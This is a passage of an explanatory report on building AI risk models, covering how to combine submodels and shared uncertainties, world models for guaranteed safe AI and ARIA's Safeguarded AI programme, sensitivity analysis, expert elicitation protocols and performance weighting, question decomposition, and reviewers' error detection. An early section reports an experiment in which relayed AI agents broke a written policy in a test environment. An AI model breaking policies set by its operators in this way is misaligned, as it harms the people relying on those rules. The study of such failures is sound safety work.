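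But neither team asked about skill. One attacker in ten is highly skilled and beats each barrier with probability 0.9, while the rest beat each barrier with probability 0.1. This agrees with both teams' results, since 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The true probability of harm is:

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045

The assembled model's estimate is too low by a factor of almost three. More data wouldn't help if each team still tested only its own barrier, because both would still find 18%. Making skill a second shared quantity and having each team report separate figures for skilled and unskilled attackers would correct the error.

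### Evidence from parts tested alone

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running code. Companies often combine several agents that share files, memory or a budget, and want to know how far tests of each agent apply to the combination.

Their results confirm that separate records can't show whether the joining condition holds, even if every record includes the shared state. For two events, such records are consistent with any joint probability between the Fréchet bounds, calculated for each state and then averaged. In the example above, the joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.09. Records that include the state and both outcomes for the same run do show whether the condition holds.

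Zhao and colleagues also give three conditions under which tests of one agent alone determine how often it will fail in the larger system:

- The tester knows how often each shared state will occur in the larger system.
- In any given state, the agent behaves the same way in the larger system as it did alone.
- The tests included every state that will occur in the larger system.

If only the last condition fails, and the agent responds to nothing except the shared state and its own randomness, the tests still confine the probability of failure to a range as wide as the probability of the untested states. Suppose the tested states contribute 0.04 to the probability of failure, and the untested states will occur 10% of the time. The agent might never fail in the untested states or always fail in them, so the probability of failure lies between 0.04 and 0.14. If the agent may behave differently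 in the larger system even in the same state, testing it in isolation puts no limit on that probability.

The researchers tried this on a relay of two agents in a test environment, where harm meant breaking a written policy. The first agent worked on some files for up to seven steps, and the second then continued from those files for up to eight. The second agent broke the policy in 11.5% of relays. Testing it alone from a clean start gave a rate of 17.8%, while starting it from saved copies of the files the first agent had left gave about 11.8%, very close to the true rate.

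The clean start happened to overstate the second agent's harm, but multiplying the two agents' separate rates understated how often both broke the policy in a relay by a factor of four. This is perhaps unsurprising, since both agents worked on the same task and some tasks were riskier than others. Even with records of each task's risk, the separate logs only narrowed the probability that both broke the policy to between 3.1% and 11.5%. The relay used two copies of one agent, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other systems. The three conditions don't depend on this experiment.

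The conditions for combining smaller models are hard to meet in models of AI misuse. An uplift trial might ask volunteers to attempt one step of an attack without first completing the earlier ones. A criminal who reaches that step in a real attack has completed the earlier ones, and is probably more skilled than the average volunteer. Even a well-run trial can therefore give the wrong estimate for the model.

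### When experts won't give one number

An expert may say only that a probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The Monte Carlo method described earlier would turn this range into a distribution, perhaps with every value equally likely, which adds information the expert didn't give. Imprecise probability instead uses a set of distributions and gives the lowest and highest answers they allow.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, use urns to explain the difference between ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight. If an urn holds one ball marked "true" and one marked "false", the probability of drawing "true" is 0.5. If nobody knows how many balls of each kind are in the urn or has any beliefs about the mixture, the uncertainty is Knightian.

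Sets of distributions are hard to join because it matters whether two modules contain the same unknown or two different ones. Suppose an attacker and a defender use the same AI system to search a program for a flaw, and each search finds it with an unknown probability p between 0.3 and 0.7. The attack works if the attacker finds the flaw and the defender misses it. If the searches are independent given p, the attack works with probability p × (1 − p), which is between 0.21 and 0.25. But if one team models the attacker, another models the defender, and each passes on only the range 0.3 to 0.7, the joined model has to allow p to differ between the two modules, and the range widens to 0.09 to 0.49.

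Liell-Cock and Staton show that this problem can come from the usual mathematics as well as from careless teamwork. They write two short programs that differ only in whether an unknown choice is shared between two branches. They list some rewriting rules that ought to be harmless, such as swapping two lines that don't affect each other, and prove that these rules would turn one program into the other. Any method that satisfies all the rules must therefore treat the programs as equal, although they describe different sets of distributions. The usual method distinguishes the programs but breaks the rule about swapping lines, so the result can depend on the order in which someone joins the parts.

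Their solution is to name every unknown choice. Two modules that use the same name share the unknown, while unknowns with different names can vary separately. They prove that the resulting bounds are never wider than those of the usual method and can be narrower. The proof covers a very small programming language, but modellers could name unknowns in any software. Somebody does have to notice that two teams are uncertain about the same thing.

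### World models for guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to use assembled models for more than forecasting. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. In their plan, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

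They argue that testing alone is too weak. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human having to intervene, it probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might drive more aggressively around such cars after getting used to them. A world model would have to include an assumption about those drivers, which people could inspect and dispute.

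Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect of the AI system and its environment that matters to the specification, and to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. Where feasible, it should also err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than can really occur, so that a proof that nothing bad happens in the model also holds in the real world. They permit a set of world models, or a distribution over them, in place of a single one.

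The plan's weakest point is that the world model must cover everything relevant, because the proof only applies to what is in the model. If the modellers overlook a way for the system to cause harm, the verifier can produce a valid proof that doesn't cover it. People therefore have to check the world model, and a model of the whole relevant world could be far too large for anyone to read.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has paid for work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that AI systems could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA abruptly stopped selecting applicants for the machine-learning part of the programme (ARIA 2025). In *Safeguarded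 AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools for modelling and proof.

Those tools are still meant to support compositional modelling. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wants a common mathematical language in which people can combine many kinds of model and express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She expects AI agents to do most of the work of writing models and proofs. Human reviewers would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using software to find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

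The applications have become narrower. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded projects in cybersecurity, on problems such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones, including work on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027. Proving properties of software is a sensible place to start, because software's behaviour is much easier to specify than that of criminals or economies. But success there would be only weak evidence that anyone can build the kind of world model Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

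### Testing the assembled model

The simplest test of an assembled model is a prior predictive check, which means simulating from the model and seeing whether the results are believable. Suppose a modeller allows for 10 to 10,000 attackers, 1 to 50 attempts each per year, a success rate of 0.1% to 10% and a cost of $100,000 to $20 million per success. Each range may look reasonable alone, but with all four at their maximum, the model gives 50,000 successful attacks and $1 trillion of damage in a year. If simulated years like this turn up often, some of the ranges are probably too wide, or the model needs a link between them. For example, a company that expects 10,000 attackers would presumably spend more on its defences, which would lower the success rate.

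Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter. Varying one input at a time is easy to do and explain. In the three-step model with independent steps, varying one probability from 0.3 to 0.7 while the others stay at 0.5 changes the probability of harm from 0.075 to 0.175. Varying all three together gives the range found earlier, 0.027 to 0.343, so varying one at a time greatly understates the total uncertainty.

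They can also miss an input's effect completely. Suppose two companies' systems stop working together if exactly one company installs an update, and each company's probability of installing it is uncertain. If one probability is 0.5, the chance of a breakdown is 0.5 whatever the other one is. Someone who starts with both at 0.5 and varies them one at a time will find that neither has any effect. Yet if one is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the chance of a breakdown is 0.82.

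Variance-based methods vary everything together and then divide the spread of the output among the inputs. The first-order Sobol index, which takes its name from the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is the share of the output's variance that comes from one input alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output and Xᵢ is the input. To find the numerator, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at some value, averages the output over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average varies as the fixed value changes. In the three-step model, with independent inputs distributed uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7, each input accounts for about 32% of the variance. The remaining 5% comes from interactions, which are effects that depend on the combination of several inputs.

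These shares depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If the range for the first step is 0.1 to 0.9 instead, its share rises to about 62% and the others fall to about 15% each, although the equation hasn't changed. An overconfident expert who gives a narrow range can therefore make an input look unimportant, and the modeller may then decide it isn't worth studying.

Dividing the variance among inputs also becomes ambiguous when the inputs depend on each other, because some of it could belong to more than one input. Shapley values, which come from the theory of sharing gains from cooperation, handle this by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought it promising to check whether inputs keep the same ranking by Shapley value when different experts supply the numbers. A stable ranking would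 suggest that the model doesn't depend too heavily on which experts the modeller asked, though Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't show that the model is accurate.

None of these methods can vary something that isn't in the model. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, a careful analyst might vary both 18% figures between 15% and 21%. The probability of harm would then range from about 0.011 to 0.022. The true value of 0.045 is well outside that range, even though both 18% figures were correct. To find the mistake, the analyst would need records of how the same attackers fared against both barriers, or a reviewer who thought to ask whether some attackers are more skilled than others.

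## Experiments on how experts state probabilities

Someone has to supply a model's probabilities however its parts are joined, and for AI this usually means asking experts. Psychologists and statisticians have studied for decades how well people state probabilities, mostly by asking questions whose answers the researchers could check. Their results can help a modeller decide how to question a group, when to split a large question into smaller ones, and how to ask about dependence.

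### Protocols for groups

Nuclear safety studies contributed a lot to formal elicitation. Werner, Hanea and Morales Napoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, report that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used expert opinion only semi-formally, while later nuclear studies followed steps that outsiders could trace. In a typical exercise today, an analyst defines the quantities, chooses the experts, tries out the questions and trains the experts with practice questions. A facilitator runs the session and asks the experts for their numbers and their reasoning. Afterwards the analyst combines the answers, shows the experts the result and documents everything.

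Groups have access to more varied information than any one member. According to research reviewed in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021), well-managed groups usually judge better than individual experts with impressive credentials. But one or two people can dominate a group. In structured protocols, everyone therefore makes a private estimate before hearing from the others, and often revises it afterwards.

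Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart throughout. They fill in a questionnaire, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually reports the median or mean of the final answers. Nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in person. But experts can't easily question each other's reasoning by questionnaire, and they may move towards the middle of the group just because they can see where it is.

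In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet in a workshop. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range for the quantity, then a median, and then quartiles, which together with the median divide the range into four equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows all the curves to the group. The experts then discuss them and agree on one distribution, which should represent what an impartial observer could reasonably believe after hearing the whole discussion. It need not match any expert's own opinion. The group's reasons are recorded with the distribution, but the quality of the result depends heavily on whether the facilitator can restrain a confident speaker.

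IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first investigate the question alone and give private estimates. For a probability, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the differences, which often come from different readings of the question. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these second estimates, so the group never has to agree. Researchers have used IDEA to estimate how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks, and a later section describes the results.

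These protocols differ most in how they turn many opinions into one. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, contrasts having experts discuss until they agree with combining their opinions by formula. Discussion lets experts exchange reasons but exposes them to social pressure. A formula avoids that pressure but relies on assumptions; a plain average, for instance, treats every expert as equally good.

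### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke's classical model replaces the plain average with a weighted one, in which each expert's weight depends on how they do on test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert states the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their distribution for the true value. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions.

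The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, using a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

I(s, p) is 0 if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. With N questions, the analyst looks up the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I(s, p). The result is the calibration score, roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

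An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score. This measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat distribution over some background range. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

Suppose a cautious expert and a confident expert each answer ten questions about percentages, with a background range of 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three values for every question.

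| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 50% and 95% values | 20, 50, 80 | 45, 50, 55 |
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.025 |
| Weight | 86% | 14% |

The confident expert's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained only five. Because those ranges are narrow, the confident expert's information score is almost eight times as high, but the cautious expert's calibration score is about 49 times as high. If the cautious expert then gives a new event a probability of 0.4 and the confident expert gives it 0.1, the weighted average is about 0.36, compared with 0.25 under equal weights. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would give the confident expert no weight.

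A single question can overturn this result. If one of the true answers had been 46 instead of 44, the confident expert's counts would be 2, 3, 3 and 2, the calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.10, and the weight from 14% to 54%. Such luck matters in practice because, as Save notes, studies often have fewer than 15 test questions.

The experts' weights also depend on the background range. Under the rule Save uses, this runs from the lowest to the highest value any expert gave, plus a tenth of that distance at each end. In the example it would run from 14 to 86. The cautious expert's distribution would then look almost flat, and the confident expert would get 62% of the weight despite being poorly calibrated, unless the analyst had set a minimum score. More experts would usually widen the range and reduce this effect.

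Analysts should test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. Otherwise, an expert who was lucky on the test questions gets a large weight, and the same luck makes that weight look justified. Analysts can rarely run a proper test in real studies, because the quantities of interest may stay unknown for years. The usual substitute is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets aside some test questions, calculates the weights from the rest, scores the combined forecast on the questions set aside, and repeats the process with a different set.

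Abigail Colson and Cooke himself ran such tests and found that performance weights beat equal weights in most studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. But equal weights were better calibrated on the hidden questions, and performance weights scored higher overall because their distributions were narrower. Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose, since someone planning for a disaster may care more about avoiding surprises than about a narrow range.

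Weights can reduce a biased expert's influence but can't correct the bias. Save built a model that tries to correct it by learning from the test questions whether each expert tends to be overconfident or to guess too low. On data from 47 real studies, the model was better calibrated than established methods, including Cooke's, and its predictions were about as accurate. Modelling the dependence between experts' errors added little. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single thesis, and each expert's correction has to be estimated from the same small number of test questions as a weight.

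### Missing branches and split branches

The experts in these protocols answer questions the modeller has written, so the wording and the list of options matter. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and one for all other problems. Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

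If the first group had put 35 cases in those three branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should have put about 40 under "all other problems", because removing branches from the diagram doesn't make those problems less common. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what was missing and assigned most of the missing cases to the branches they could see. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects, but splitting one branch into two made people think it more important.

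Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing cases. People may judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, which is very easy when it is on the page. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The experiment varied what people were told about where the tree came from, and separately recorded which causes they could think of and how they sorted them. Ease of recall was a broad problem, and uncertainty about the categories sometimes made it worse.

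This suggests that when a risk model leaves out routes to harm, experts may not notice the gap and allow for it in their other answers, and a reviewer may not find the total suspiciously low. The mechanics knew cars well and still didn't compensate for the gap. People seem unlikely to do better with AI, where nobody has experience of most of the possible failures. A leak term is also hard to elicit, because people tend to underestimate categories like "some other route".

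In 1994 Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account, support theory, which explains both the missing branches and the split ones. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can seem more or less convincing. If s is the support that a person finds for a description, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

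Listing the ways A could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to increase A's support. Suppose "someone will steal the company's AI model this year" has a support of 3, and "nobody will" has 7. The judged probability of theft is then 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3. If the question mentions theft by an employee, by hackers and by a supplier, the support for theft might rise to 4 and the judged probability to 4/(4 + 7), or about 0.36, even though nothing about the company has changed. If someone judges the probability of each kind of theft separately and adds the answers, the total can be higher still.

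A modeller can therefore influence the estimate without meaning to. Splitting "harm happens" into alternative routes and adding up their probabilities tends to raise the estimate. Splitting it into conditions that must all hold and multiplying their probabilities may lower the estimate if people state marginal probabilities for the later steps, as in the earlier example with a shared cause. Two modellers with the same experts could get very different results if one used an OR gate with many branches and the other used a long chain of AND gates.

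Direct estimates for combined events are also biased. Werner and colleagues report that experts tend to overestimate the probability that several things all happen and to underestimate the probability that at least one of them does. If someone's direct estimate that all the events happen is higher than the product of their separate estimates, either the direct estimate or the product could be wrong.

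### When splitting a question improves accuracy

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, compared two ways of estimating quantities that the researchers could look up in an almanac. Some participants directly gave five points of a probability distribution for each quantity. Others gave distributions for the quantity's components and then combined them. To estimate the number of teachers in a country, for example, someone might estimate the number of pupils and divide by the average class size. In one version the experimenters chose the components and the formula, and in another the participants chose their own.

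Splitting made no significant difference to the accuracy of the medians or to calibration, whoever chose the components, but it did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates were usually too low, and many true values fell above people's 99th percentiles. Split estimates were usually too high, and many true values fell below people's 1st percentiles. Someone who saw only the split estimates might therefore mistake them for a correction of the direct ones.

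Splitting did help in Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher's *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). In two experiments, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and with the help of a related event. If A is the event in question and B is the related one, the split answer is the average of P(A | B) and P(A | not B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not B. This is the same calculation used earlier for a model that might be flawed.

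For a question about AI, A might be "a system passes a certain test by December" and B might be "a developer releases a new system by October". Someone might give B a probability of 0.6, and give A a probability of 0.8 if B happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. Their overall probability for A is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The split answers were more accurate under a quadratic scoring rule, the same kind as the Brier score. They were also more reliable, meaning the students' answers changed less when they filled in the questionnaire again. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic, which averages out some of the random error and makes answers less extreme. A weighted average always lies between the two conditional probabilities it combines.

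Some people who build AI risk models have cited this experiment in favour of asking experts narrow questions, but it supports a different way of splitting questions from the one their models mainly use. Those models mostly multiply probabilities along a chain, and errors in a product have no such tendency to average out.

An online essay, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, makes a similar objection to other evidence. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how few experiments had compared split forecasts with a control group. In one such experiment, people forecast more accurately from a series of past values when they judged its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. In another, splitting helped when several special events had disturbed the series at once. Lawrence and colleagues also repeat a warning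 that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller questions are less familiar or harder to think about than the original, or if answering so many of them tires people.

The essay points out that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern is very different from multiplying the probabilities of several yes/no events. Another version of it, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, lists Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 work on AI risk among the forecasts that multiply probabilities this way. An experiment on forecasts of compound events provides a closer test. Forecasts that the researchers calculated from people's marginal and conditional probabilities were no better calibrated than the same people's direct forecasts, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The forecasters were untrained, so the result may not hold for experts who have practised giving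 conditional probabilities.

Extra effort may also explain some of the benefits of splitting a question. People who split a question usually think for longer, and they might do just as well if they spent the same amount of time on the original question.

### Why errors cancel or compound

In the invented three-step model, an expert's errors can offset each other or compound. If the true probability of each step, given the earlier ones, is 0.5, the probability of harm is 0.125. An expert who answers 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 gets 0.12, only 4% too low. An expert who answers 0.6 at every step is also off by no more than 0.1 each time, but gets 0.216, which is 73% too high. One who answers 0.4 every time gets 0.064, about half the true value.

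If the three errors are independent and each is typically 20% of the true value, the typical error in the product is about √3 × 20%, or 35%. Splitting then improves accuracy only if a direct estimate would typically be off by more than 35%. A direct estimate of a rare event may well be that far off, since people find it hard to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If the errors all come from the same source, such as general pessimism about AI, they don't cancel and the typical error can reach 60% or more.

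A weighted average, by contrast, can reduce random error. If the related event B has a known probability of 0.5, and the two conditional probabilities have independent errors of about 0.1, the error in the result is only about 0.07. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general formula for the random error in a split estimate as a function of the properties of its components. Asking someone the same questions repeatedly and averaging the answers would also reduce random error, but it would not correct a consistent pessimism.

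A model with substantial errors can still make some accurate predictions if the errors cancel. After the Chernobyl accident, thirteen European research groups received the same data on fallout, soil and diet, and each independently modelled how much radioactive caesium people would have in their bodies. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* compares two of the groups. One group's predictions for 1989 were nearly perfect. The other wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil, which made its 1989 predictions too low, but it also overestimated how much caesium levels varied between people. These errors offset each other at the upper end of the distribution, so the group's predictions for the most contaminated people were about right. A reviewer who checked only those predictions would have missed both errors.

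### Asking about dependence

A modeller can ask experts about dependence in several ways that are mathematically almost equivalent. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared the accuracy of six of them in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues' review, the participants were business students with some basic training in statistics. They judged the dependence between pairs such as people's height and weight, or the returns on individual stocks and on a stock index, and the researchers compared their answers with real data.

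The table shows five of the methods. The third column gives the correct answer if the true correlation is 0.5 and height and weight follow a joint normal distribution.

| Method | Example question | Correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between height and weight? | 0.5 | Most accurate |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the link, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 5 or 6 | Good accuracy and coherence |
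| Concordance | If one of two people is taller, how likely is that person to be heavier too? | 0.67 | Reasonably accurate, rarely incoherent |
| Conditional probability | If someone's height is above the median, how likely is it that their weight is too? | 0.67 | Fourth of six for accuracy, among the worst for coherence |
| Joint probability | How likely is someone to be below the median for both? | 0.33 | Least accurate, often gives impossible correlations |

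People did best with the most technical question, perhaps partly because answers to the other questions have to be converted into correlations, which can magnify a small mistake. Someone who gives a joint probability of 0.40 instead of 0.33 implies a correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.5. The same error of 0.07 in the conditional probability implies a correlation of 0.67. The Fréchet bounds rule out any joint probability above 0.5 here.

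Other researchers disagree about asking for correlations directly. Some studies in the review found that even trained statisticians struggled to estimate a correlation, including when they were looking at a scatterplot. Werner and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to participants knowing enough statistics. Training and feedback also improved accuracy in later rounds. An expert in biology or computer security who has never worked with correlations might do better with the verbal scale or the concordance question, provided they can imagine drawing two cases from a familiar population.

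In an experiment with more specialised participants, fourteen experts with training in statistics judged links between sulphur dioxide emissions and fine particles in the air in Alabama. Some gave correlations and others gave conditional probabilities. The three most accurate experts had given correlations, but conditional probabilities performed better on average. The groups had also worked with different versions of the model, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

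Correlations, like probabilities, can be impossible together even if each one is reasonable. Suppose an expert says that an AI system's skill at writing malware has a correlation of 0.9 with its skill at evading detection and also 0.9 with its skill at planning attacks. The correlation between evading detection and planning must then be at least:

0.9 × 0.9 − √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

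An expert who answers 0.3 has described something that can't exist. The analyst can tell the expert the allowed range in advance, but this makes the question less intuitive. The analyst can also adjust the answers afterwards, but the expert may not accept the result.

Few experiments report how often such contradictions occur. In one that Werner and colleagues discuss, researchers compared five ways of eliciting a covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, for pairs such as male and female life expectancy in the same country. They classed more than 15% of the responses as inconsistent. For one method, they asked experts how much their uncertainty about one quantity would shrink after learning the other. The answers often suggested a negative link or none, although every real link was positive. In another experiment, people gave much more coherent conditional probabilities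 when the researchers showed them a table of all the joint probabilities, because they could then see how their answers fitted together.

Conditional probabilities remain popular despite these results. The review covers 53 case studies in which experts supplied information about dependence. About 61% of the applications used Bayesian networks, which require conditional probabilities. Asking for them directly avoids a conversion, but it makes many models depend on one of the harder kinds of question. The experts rated conditional and joint probabilities as the most difficult to give, and they became more concerned as the number of conditions in a question grew, as it does for later steps in a long chain of attack.

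People often mix up the two directions of a conditional probability. In cybersecurity, an expert may know that most successful break-ins start with a fraudulent email, and so give a high probability that a fraudulent email leads to a break-in. That probability could be tiny, because attackers send huge numbers of them. People also overestimate a conditional probability when they see the condition as a cause. In a 2018 chapter, Werner and colleagues recommend asking for frequencies, such as "out of 1,000 emails, how many would lead to a break-in?", and having experts set out their reasoning first. They also suggest prompting for alternative scenarios and choosing experts with different backgrounds, to counter the tendency to think of only one causal story.

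Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging over more experts, and over more methods of asking the same expert, could also improve estimates of correlation, though each addition helped less than the one before. A modeller with access to only three specialists could therefore ask each for a correlation and a concordance probability, convert one to match the other, and average the two.

In the same research, averaging only the best performers reduced the error considerably further, but the best performers are easier to identify afterwards than in advance. Werner and colleagues describe a rainfall study in which the experts who were best calibrated on single quantities were not the best at judging dependence. Weights from an ordinary set of Cooke's test questions may therefore be wrong for a question about correlation. To weight experts on dependence, an analyst needs test questions about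 dependence and enough data to know the true answers.

### From almanacs to AI

Most participants in these experiments were students answering questions about almanac facts or everyday quantities such as height. They had seen thousands of tall and short people before being asked for a correlation, but no expert has comparable experience of how attackers' skill relates to the damage they cause with AI. The finding that people do best when asked directly for a correlation is therefore weak evidence about how to question AI experts. The warnings about contradictory answers and compounding errors apply to any subject because they follow from the arithmetic.

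Cooke's model could in principle be useful for AI, because it tests the experts themselves instead of relying on results from students. Test questions could ask about an AI system's score in an evaluation that its developer has finished but not yet published, or the number of incidents in a database that the experts haven't seen. Such questions go out of date quickly once the answers are public. A larger problem is that doing well on them may be only weak evidence of doing well on the questions that matter. For example, someone who knows how fast benchmark scores rise may have no special insight into whether criminals will change their methods.

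*Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* notes that the protocols mostly help groups estimate single parameters, while individual analysts usually choose a model's structure without comparable safeguards. A group could apply the same steps to structure by having each expert separately draw a diagram of causes, then comparing the diagrams before anyone gives a number. In an Australian exercise on forest fires, groups of people with varied backgrounds drew their own diagrams. One group built its model around moisture and another around microclimate, whereas a single analyst would probably have drawn only one of these.

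Recent research has moved towards surveys of AI experts, where question wording can also change the answers, and towards language models that play the part of experts. Later sections cover both. Neither replaces a controlled comparison of direct and split forecasts on questions about AI, which would be quick to run. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* estimates that four forecasters working in parallel could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question. Both kinds of forecast would take the same time, so extra effort couldn't explain a difference between them. If the questions were about AI developments due within a few months, the forecasters could score the results before the systems they had in mind were obsolete.

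## How well reviewers find errors in a model

A model's builders can make mistakes when combining numbers, even if those numbers were carefully elicited. Many forecasting models are spreadsheets or short programs, and people often make mistakes in both. In 14 laboratory experiments with 967 participants, people working alone made mistakes in about 3.9% of spreadsheet cells. At that rate, if mistakes in different cells are independent, a 100-cell model has about a 98% chance of containing at least one.

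### Searching for planted errors

Researchers can measure how well people review a model by planting errors in it and counting how many they find. In Panko's *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. The students found 63% of the errors alone, and the groups found 83%. The students were overconfident when they worked alone. Inspection of program code has given similar results, and an earlier paper by Panko cites experiments in which people caught about half of the errors.

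In the group meetings, the three members found no errors that they hadn't already found individually, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. If the members had merged their lists without meeting, they would have done at least as well.

Pooling also helped less than it would have if the students had missed errors independently. Three independent reviewers who each find 63% of the errors should together find about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The groups probably found fewer because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose each student has a 95% chance of finding each of four easy errors and a 31% chance of finding each of four hard ones. One student then finds 63% of the errors on average, and three together find about 84%, which is very close to the real result.

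It is also difficult to tell how many errors remain when some are harder to find than others. A common method compares two reviewers' lists. If each reviewer finds 6 errors and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9. This estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In the example with easy and hard errors, two students would find about 6.1 different errors on average, and the estimated total would be about 6.4. They would think they had found nearly all the errors, although about two of the eight remained.

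*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team in 88 inspections, drawing them from a pool of 11 experienced professional developers. Larger teams didn't always find more defects. How the researchers organised the inspections explained only about 2% of the variation in the number of defects found, while the code and the individual reviewers explained about 50%. When commissioning a review, choosing good reviewers is therefore probably more important than adding more of them.

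How well reviewers find errors also depends on the kind of error. In an experiment on building spreadsheets, 79% of the models that people built alone contained errors. Groups of four made significantly fewer errors and were especially good at avoiding omissions. The researchers also distinguished "Eureka" errors, which are easy to prove once someone notices them, from "Cassandra" errors, which are hard to demonstrate even to teammates. Panko attributes the high rate of Cassandra errors partly to the participants' lack of accounting knowledge.

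A wrong cell reference in an AI risk model is a Eureka error, which is easy to prove once someone finds it. A mistaken assumption that two steps of an attack are independent is more like a Cassandra error, because the reviewer may have no data to prove it wrong and the modeller can reasonably disagree. Experiments with planted errors mostly measure how well reviewers find mistakes with a known correct answer, so their detection rates are probably too high for disputed assumptions.

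### Several teams, one installation

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can give several teams the same problem and compare their models. The European Commission did this for industrial accidents in its Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazard Analysis, which ran from 1988 to 1990. The teams studied an ammonia store. According to CORDIS, the Commission's database of research projects, the aims included finding the size and origin of the uncertainties. CORDIS also lists a plan by one participant, the consultancy Technica, to analyse the site once quickly with its software's default settings and once with more carefully prepared data. Comparing the two analyses would show how much the extra effort changed the results.

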